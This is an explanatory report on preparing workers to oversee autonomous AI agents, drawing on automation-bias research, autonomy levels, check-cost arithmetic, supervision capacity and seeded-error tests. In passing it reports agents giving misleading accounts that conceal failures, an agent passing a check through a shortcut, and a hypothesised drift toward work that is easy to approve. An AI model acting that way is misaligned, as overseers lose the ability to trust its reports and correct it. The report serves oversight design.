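# Preparing Workers to Use and Oversee Autonomous AI Systems

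## What changes when an AI system works on its own

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task of several steps, using software tools, without a person specifying each step. The person who hands over the task usually remains responsible for the result, so they also take on oversight, which means checking the agent's work and being able to correct, stop or reverse it. People did similar work long before language models existed. Pilots watched autopilots, and operators in power stations and chemical works watched automatic controllers. Psychologists and engineers spent decades studying how well they did it, and most of the vocabulary for overseeing agents comes from that research. The researchers were not thinking of a system that could handle a company's correspondence for a day, and they did not test their ideas on agents.

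### One instruction, two kinds of system

Suppose a finance officer wants to find out which suppliers the company paid twice last quarter and get the money back. With a chatbot, which gives one answer to each query, the officer exports the payment records, pastes them in and asks for likely duplicates. The chatbot returns a list, but the officer still has to open the invoices, remove false matches and write to the suppliers. An error in the list wastes a few minutes, because the officer sees it before anyone outside the office does.

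An agent gets the same request as a single instruction, along with access to the accounting system and the office mail. It queries the ledger and decides to count payments as duplicates if they went to the same supplier, for the same amount, within thirty days. It finds 41 pairs, opens the invoices and discards 12 pairs as ordinary repeat orders. It then writes and sends 29 letters asking for refunds, enters the expected refunds in the books and reports that the job is done. It may have stopped during the work with a permission prompt, a request that a person approve a single action before the agent takes it. The software may also have kept a trace, the record of the agent's plan, steps and sources that is shown to the user.

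Suppose that four of the 29 pairs were instalments on a contract, equal sums due three weeks apart. Four suppliers get a demand for money they do not owe, and the books show refunds that will never come. This is a silent error, a mistake that no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals. With the agent, the officer has to judge a rule that somebody else chose and that was applied in steps nobody watched, whereas the chatbot gave the officer a list to judge.

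*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents in general produce many intermediate actions and outputs, faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users have to follow this work while also pursuing the goal that prompted the request. It is a position paper, but this point is hard to dispute, because if the officer reopened every invoice behind all 41 pairs, the agent would have saved little work beyond the typing.

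### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. Skilled professionals are first timed on each task, and the agent then attempts it in six independent runs (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

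The 27-hour figure, more than three working days, measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than the professionals. Those professionals start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knows the workplace might need much less time. The tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria and are mostly in software, machine learning and security. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks.

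The 50% threshold matters most to people who design workplaces, because few managers would give unsupervised work to a clerk who failed half the time. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The 27-hour figure therefore measures how much work an agent can now attempt with a fair chance of finishing, but not how much of that work can go unchecked.

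### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether the officer reads the 29 letters or approves them unread depends a good deal on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks or overrides the system's work. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other things, including workload, time, the effort of engaging the system and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because switching it on is too much trouble, and a clerk with a long queue may accept work despite having some doubts about it.

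Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. In the refund example, the agent was right about 25 pairs in 29, or 86%. An officer who expects roughly that is well calibrated. One who expects no mistakes trusts too much, and one who expects mostly mistakes trusts too little. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. If the agent is right 95% of the time on invoices and 60% on contracts, an officer who is very confident in its work on invoices and fairly confident in its work on contracts has poor resolution. Specificity is whether people trust particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. An officer with high specificity might accept the agent's sums, read its interpretation of contracts closely, and check both more carefully after the supplier changes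 its invoice format.

People who are suspicious of automation do not necessarily supervise it better. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can and cannot do. Although this is a single surprising result, it is a reason not to pick reviewers by temperament.

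Workers can err through overreliance, which is accepting wrong work from the system, or underreliance, which is rejecting or redoing correct work. Lee and See describe an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

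Parasuraman and Riley named these outcomes in 1997, and their terms are still used. "Use" is the neutral term for choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions; the term does not imply bad intent. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing automation, which they attribute mainly to false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the target event is. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and a checker flags every fraud along with 2% of honest payments. For every thousand payments, it raises about 21 alarms, of which 20 are false. Staff who learn to ignore the checker are responding sensibly to experience, but they will also ignore its alarms about real fraud.

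Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, "abuse", describes what happens when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the people who must work with it. The designers and managers may never use the system themselves, while the workers are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. On this view, whoever designed the job is partly to blame when a reviewer carelessly trusts the system or stubbornly rejects it.

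### What automation does to the supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the most influential paper in this literature, explains why the jobs that automation leaves to people go badly. It discusses process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and tries to remove him by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and with two large duties, checking that the machine is working and taking over when it is not.

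Operators need practice to stay skilled enough to take over from an automated system. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be no better than an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. They develop it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and they don't retain classroom instruction without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Because operators take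 over when something unusual has gone wrong, they need to be more skilled than average at a time when automation has made them less skilled.

Vigilance studies going back to 1950 found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log so that they look at the display, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check it. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She ends with the irony that the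 most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Not all of this applies to office work. The finance officer doesn't have to adjust a valve within seconds, and Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display for rare events, which is different from reading a list of 29 letters. The point about knowledge applies more directly. An officer who has matched payments by hand for years knows that contracts are paid in instalments, but one who has only approved the agent's matches may not have learned this.

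Bainbridge argued from examples and other people's studies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, directly compared people working with and without an automated monitoring aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, with each flight lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons when gauges went into the red. For half of the students, the aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always right.

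Over 100 events the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. These were seeded errors, mistakes planted on purpose to measure whether people catch them. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the averages:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
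| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first two rows show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. The correct reading was on the screen in every case, but only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions. The last two rows are just as important because they show that the aid also helped. Its users gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are.

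Surveying staff about their trust in an agent may not show how much they rely on it. When Skitka's students were asked afterwards how reliable the aid had been, they estimated about 82%, but it had been 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave. They had still relied on it too much. Trainers who had only a questionnaire to go on would have tried to increase the students' trust when they needed to reduce their reliance.

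The students were earning course credit, nobody's life or money was at stake, and a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had responded. An insurer or an accounts department would probably not see the same 41%. But the experiment does show that warning people that the machine makes mistakes was not enough to make them look at the gauges, even though nearly all of them understood and remembered the warning.

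### Why calibration is harder with an agent

The students could at least have checked, because every instrument was in view and each event was over in seconds. A person overseeing an agent loses much of that opportunity to check.

Lee and See identify three grounds for trusting a machine: performance, or what it has achieved so far; process, or how it works; and purpose, or what its designers built it for. Trust is volatile when it rests on only one of these and can be quite stable when it rests on several. The officer has little evidence of the refund agent's process. The thirty-day rule appears somewhere in a long trace, and the closing summary may omit it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures, so even an officer who reads the summaries carefully may be misled. The officer therefore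 has to base trust mostly on the agent's performance.

People learn how well an agent performs slowly, though, and only in part. Bainbridge observed that people controlling a process by hand often see the results of their actions within seconds, soon enough to correct their own errors. But a supplier who gets a mistaken demand may object six weeks later, when the officer has already approved another run, or may pay without objecting. If only one of the four wrongly charged suppliers complains, the agent will seem to the officer to have been right 28 times in 29 (97%), when it was right 25 times (86%). The officer can weigh the evidence carefully and still overestimate the agent's accuracy, because the other three errors were never reported.

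Wrong work also tends to look finished. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that operators don't see the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Language models tend to fail inconspicuously, in clean prose and plausible tables. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some had done so knowingly, on work they thought unimportant. Others noticed only after something visibly went wrong, in one case a citation to an article that did not exist. Several said they had stopped checking because earlier output had been good. Twelve people's recollections cannot show how common this is, but in the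 programming experiment that followed, participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

One good piece of work from a human colleague is fair evidence about the next, but AI agents are less consistent across tasks. METR gives the example of an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether a user called it dependable or gave up on it would have depended on which tasks they tried first. Newer models can do more, but their abilities are still uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged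 none of the results useful, although coding ability had kept growing exponentially. An officer needs the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, which a user can acquire only one kind of task at a time.

Even that knowledge soon goes out of date, because the system keeps changing. METR's log of the models it has measured includes four successive OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026, namely GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. An office that rents its agent from a supplier may get a new model overnight, with no change to the product's name or interface. The operator of a paper mill could spend years learning how one controller behaved. But a finance officer who found out in January that the agent mistakes instalments for duplicates may still be checking for that error in June, when the agent no longer makes it but makes a different one.

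## Dividing the work between the person and the agent

An insurance company's claims office might have 20 handlers and an agent that reads each new claim, requests missing documents from the claimant and pays small sums. Handlers still decide the large claims and all refusals. Before training anyone, the manager has to decide which of the agent's steps a person will check routinely and which a person will check only if a claimant complains. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions an internal claims pipeline as a system that one organisation can govern on its own because it controls every agent involved. The manager can therefore choose the checks herself, and has little excuse for simply accepting the supplier's default settings.

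### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the usual vocabulary for this decision in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For an insurance claim about a burst pipe, the agent might collect the plumber's invoice and the photographs, work out whether the policy covers the damage, choose a sum and send the payment. An office could fully automate the information gathering and still leave the choice of sum to a claims handler.

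The degrees come from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries it out unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A difference of one level can have a large effect. If the handler who reviews an agent's payments goes home ill, the agent makes no payments at level 5 but makes all of them at level 6.

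Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of their work. They wanted designers to judge each level of automation first by its effect on the workload, awareness, complacency and skill of the people still in the job, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

The model has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may describe operators in complex systems poorly, because the outcome probably depends on many other factors. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale, on which more automation must mean less human control. He wants designs with high levels of both. For example, an agent could pay small claims by itself but hold every payment until six in the evening so that any handler can cancel it.

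### Five roles for the person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy for agents built on language models, based on what each level leaves for the user to do. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without the user's involvement, and they treat this as a decision separate from the agent's capability. A crude agent that runs all day in the background therefore has much more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult someone before each action. To show this, they describe how the same agent would handle one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at each of the five levels.

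| The user's role | What the user does | The same request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on demand | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis |
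| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user comments but cannot take over |
| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | The user supplies a password and confirms the format of the report |
| Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

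The agent asks consultants and approvers different kinds of questions. In a claims office, it might ask a handler acting as a consultant which of two repair estimates looks more realistic, and the handler would have to think about the repairs to answer. It would ask a handler acting as an approver whether to pay $1,400 on the lower estimate, and the handler could answer in a second without having seen either estimate. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger that approvers will rubber-stamp requests and leave it as an open problem.

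They suggest the operator's role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver's for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little damage. They are wary of the observer's role, but say it can make sense in a closed test environment or where someone has shown that the user's interventions make the result worse. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the scheme's five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

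A single level for the whole agent is too coarse, though, because the appropriate level can differ across the four stages. The same handler can be an observer while the agent gathers the documents for a claim and an operator when it comes to refusing the claim.

### Sorting the tasks

The choice of role depends mainly on what an error costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily a person can tell that it has happened. For the claims office, the sorting might come out like this:

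| Task | Cost of an error | Can the office undo it? | Ease of checking | Handler's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying details into the file | Small until a later step uses them | Yes, before a payment goes out | Easy, against the claim form | Observer |
| Requesting documents | Delay and annoyance | Mostly | Easy, from the letter | Observer |
| Paying a small claim | Moderate | Partly, if the claimant returns the money | Moderate; the handler must read the policy | Approver, at least for doubtful claims |
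| Valuing a large loss | High | Partly | Hard; it may take a specialist | Collaborator |
| Refusing a claim | High for the claimant | Only if somebody notices | Hard | Operator |

The office can undo an error only if somebody notices it. A mistaken refusal becomes permanent if the claimant believes the letter and so never writes back, even though a refusal is in principle the easiest decision in the table to reverse, since the company still has the money. An overpayment at least leaves a discrepancy in the accounts that somebody could notice.

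Checking is easy when it takes much less work than redoing the task. Comparing a date with a form takes seconds, while judging whether damp came from a burst pipe or from years of neglect may mean repeating the whole assessment. Reid and colleagues observe that agents work best in software engineering because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, which also gives developers a good signal for training the models. They think agents struggle most in fields that lack this immediate verification, such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the answer. If they are right, agents tend to do worse at work that people find hard to check, so an office that delegates such work will get more errors and catch a smaller share of them.

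### When a check is worth its cost

Paying small claims falls in the middle of the table, and there the manager can do a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has made an error on a claim, *d* the chance that a check catches an error that is there, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. On average a check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

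*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent gets 4% of small claims wrong. An error costs the office $2,000 on average, including the money, correspondence and repair work, and a check costs $20 in handler time. A check that catches half of the errors is worth 0.04 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $40, which is twice its cost. A check that catches a fifth of them is worth only $16, so the office loses an average of $4 per check. The break-even catch rate is the cost of a check divided by the average loss from errors per claim, here $20 ÷ (0.04 × $2,000), or 25%. The office should improve or drop any check that falls below that rate. Most managers know roughly what an hour of a handler's time costs, but they are less likely to know the catch rate. The office has to measure it, for instance by adding known errors to claims and counting how many the handlers catch.

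Better agents make checking less worthwhile. If a new model lowers the error rate to 1%, the check that catches half the errors is worth only $10, and even a perfect check would only cover its cost.

An average error rate can also combine low and high rates for different kinds of claims. Out of 1,000 small claims, perhaps 800 are plain, with an error rate of 1%, and 200 are awkward, with a rate of 16%. That makes 40 errors, 8 in the plain claims and 32 in the awkward ones, which is still 4% overall. If handlers check everything and catch half the errors, they prevent $40,000 of losses at a cost of $20,000. If they check only the awkward claims, they prevent $32,000 of losses at a cost of $4,000. The office lets four more errors through but ends up $8,000 better off. This works only if someone can identify the awkward claims beforehand. The office also still needs to check a random sample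 of the plain claims to notice if their error rate rises.

The rule leaves out the errors that checking introduces. Suppose handlers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct payments they check, and each mistake costs $500. That reduces the value of each check by 0.96 × 0.02 × $500, or $9.60, so the gain from a check that catches half the errors falls from $20 to about $10. The rule also treats a hundred losses of $2,000 as equal to one loss of $200,000, which a small firm might not survive. For errors of that size, a fixed limit on what the agent can pay is safer than relying on averages.

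### How many runs one person can supervise

Even worthwhile checks have to fit into the handlers' day. Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem, the number of robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Fan-out is the neglect time divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If a handler can leave a run of the agent alone for 20 minutes, and each intervention takes 5, the handler can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 runs, attending to one while the other four continue.

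This assumes that the handler can switch between runs instantly, but someone who returns to a claim after four others has to remember whose kitchen it was and what the agent has already asked for. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of regaining context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however good the robots are. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) add the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator to the time each intervention takes. If regaining context takes 3 minutes, a handler can manage 20 ÷ (5 + 3) + 1 = 3.5 runs, so about three. An office of 20 handlers should therefore plan for 60 runs at a time instead of 100.

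Three runs may still be too many for one handler. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If regaining context counts as work, a handler with three runs is busy for 24 minutes in every 28, or 86% of the time. With two runs, the figure is 57%.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula in a simulation in which each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft. Once they included waiting times, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not realise that an aircraft needed them. It fell by 36% even when the automation was advanced enough that operators handled only exceptions. An approver's role is similar, which suggests that an agent that asks for help only occasionally will still spend time waiting for a handler whose attention is elsewhere.

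The formula gives an upper limit and assumes that the runs are similar and independent. After a storm, claims arrive together and go wrong together, so a handler may face three problems at once and then none for an hour. In office work, the 20-minute neglect time is also partly the handler's guess, because an agent that has misread a policy keeps working at full speed, whereas a simple robot visibly stops when it meets a tree. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can manage alone from the time the person believes it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people handle, and that people fall further short of the limit as the gap between these two times grows. A nervous handler who checks each run every 10 minutes can supervise only 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3 runs, even before allowing time to regain context.

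As agents improve, the neglect time grows, and the formula starts to give implausibly large numbers. If each run needed no attention for four hours, one handler could supervise 240 ÷ 8 + 1 = 31 runs. However, after four hours the handler has much more to catch up on. If regaining context takes half an hour instead of 3 minutes, each interaction takes 35 minutes instead of 8, and the handler can supervise only 240 ÷ 35 + 1, or just under eight.

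### When the person makes the result worse

These calculations assume that involving a person improves the work on balance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined this assumption using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

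The result depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments, with the same design and interface throughout, shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
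| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. For the hotel reviews, involving a person raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, so it would not have been worthwhile even if the person's labor had been free.

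Tasks that required choosing between fixed options showed losses (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that required creating something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain (*g* = 0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Deciding whether to pay a claim is a choice between options, so the figure for losses is the relevant one for the claims office.

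These results do not justify letting the agent make payments without the handlers. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person then made the final decision about the same case. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was positive (*g* = 0.22), but that is far too few experiments to rely on. The results are also averages, so they give little information about the rare disaster that a reviewer might be there to prevent. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that the comparison with people alone is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

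The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. This time, experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results on both measures. That favours giving the handler and the agent separate steps over having both judge the same claim, but the team warns that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

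The claims office can use a few hundred closed claims to compare how well the handlers decide alone, the agent decides alone, and the two decide together. If the agent alone does best on simple claims, the handlers should spend their time on other work.

### Whether people can keep up the checking

A division of work that seems sensible at first may not last. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person in the process can oversee an agent only if they know what it can do, can see what it is doing, have some control over it and can step in before the damage is done. They find that builders concentrate on ways of stepping in, such as pause buttons, and neglect the knowledge and visibility people need to know when to use them.

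Passi and Singh's main evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed, and only a later audit of the steps exposed the shortcut. But auditing can be slow. In another study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour, and a $20 check doesn't pay for much reading time.

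Monitoring an agent while it works leaves time to prevent harm, but the person has to make sense of a large amount of detail at the agent's speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, handled this by watching a few telling signs. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if a plot of the two didn't show this, he knew at once that something was wrong. This check could still miss an error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looked plausible.

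Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the run starts. The laboratory's scientists argued over how much to put in the instructions. If they wrote too little, the agent had to invent its own method, but if they wrote too much, they had done the intellectual work themselves. The claims office would face the same choice about how much of its claims manual to include.

These cases come from one laboratory, where the scientists' job was to find the agents' faults. They show that such failures occur, but nobody counted how often. A busy handler would probably catch fewer of them than the scientists did.

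Mitchell and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They say Bainbridge's point about skills fading without practice applies to work with agents too, and that people who approve one request after another stop reading them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents will come to produce work that is easy to approve, and tired reviewers will approve still more of it.

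The evidence for this feedback loop is uneven. The most relevant study that Mitchell and colleagues cite observed experienced programmers supervising coding agents. The programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they do not show that the programmers had become worse at their jobs. Other evidence comes from people's own reports or from tasks other than oversight. One study, for example, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues lack a study that follows the same overseers for a year or two and measures which errors they catch.

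Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is unfolding. This explains why adapting would be harder, but not why it would be impossible. Their reply to those who trust in better tools is stronger. They accept that tools help, but argue that they cannot relieve the fatigue of a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack. Some also expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that training on people's preferences relies on the judgement of the same tired reviewers.

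Both works, which Passi co-wrote, say that users cannot carry the burden alone and ask builders and employers to share it. They differ over what would be enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* attributes failed oversight mainly to a lack of time, authority, information and training, which an organisation can supply. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a handler who has all of these will still get worse at the job unless the office also arranges for her to keep practising it. Both could be true, and the loss of skill is easier to overlook because it takes months to appear.

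It also affects which practice an office should depend on. A handler can steer a run or audit a sample of finished claims in the morning, when rested, and the manager can assign the audit to someone who didn't approve the payments. Live monitoring has to happen whenever the agent is working, however tired the handler is, and it is the practice most exposed to the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

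Their remedies include rotating people between assisted and unassisted work and having them regularly do the job without AI. The office should include unassisted work in its staffing plan from the start. If each handler spends one day in ten settling claims without the agent, 18 of the 20 are supervising on any given day, and the limit drops from 60 runs to 54. But the office also gets a steady supply of claims that people decided alone, which it needs anyway to check whether its handlers are still better than the agent.

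## Testing whether users catch the agent's errors

The claims office can't calculate its catch rate from ordinary records, because they don't show which errors handlers missed, and a payment that a handler stopped may have been correct. The office can count misses only if it knows beforehand which claims are wrong, so it needs to seed some claims with known errors.

### Setting up the test

Before launch, the manager can take 40 closed claims, run the agent on them in a copy of the claims system so that no money moves, and put errors into ten of them. The best errors to use are ones the agent has already made. If in a pilot it paid for damp that had built up over years as if a pipe had burst, relied on an invoice for the flat next door, and failed to deduct the claimant's share of the loss, the manager can copy these mistakes into other claims. Each error has to appear consistently throughout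 the file. If the agent's summary gives one sum and its letter another, handlers can spot the error from the mismatch, but the test is meant to measure how well they find silent errors.

A second claims specialist should then read all 40 files, including the 30 that are supposed to be correct. If one of those 30 contains a real error, handlers who spot it will be marked wrong. The specialist should also confirm that a handler could find each planted error from what is on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which can succeed only if the overseer can notice them. If the plumber's report needed to spot an error is missing from the file, a low score doesn't measure the handler's skill.

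The handlers work through the claims in random order, with their usual screens and time pressure. For each claim, the office records the decision, the reason for any flag, the minutes spent and the handler's confidence on a scale of 1 to 5. The reason matters because a handler who flags the damp claim over a misspelt address has not found the error.

Staff should know that the office runs such tests and why, but not which claims are planted. Someone will eventually recognise a planted claim, and handlers who discover a secret test have good reason to distrust what the manager next tells them about the agent. The office should repeat the test a few times a year with new errors, and whenever the supplier changes the model.

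### Separating skill from caution

Suppose two handlers take the test and get these results:

| | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged, of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Correct claims flagged, of 30 | 3 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.77 | −0.77 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong claims that a handler flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims they flag. The manager would retrain A and use B as an example if she judged them by hit rate. She would do the opposite if she judged them by correct decisions, since A got 31 of the 40 claims right and B only 21. But a handler who approved all 40 without opening them would get 30 right, one fewer than A.

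Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Imagine that every claim gives the handler some impression of wrongness. Impressions from correct claims form a bell curve, and those from wrong claims form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The handler flags any claim above a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, or *c*, is how far the cut-off lies above or below the midpoint between them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

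d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

For A, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. For B, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, which is also 1.03. A handler with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong claims from correct ones. A handler with a d′ of 1.03 who saw a wrong claim and a correct one side by side would pick out the wrong one about 77% of the time.

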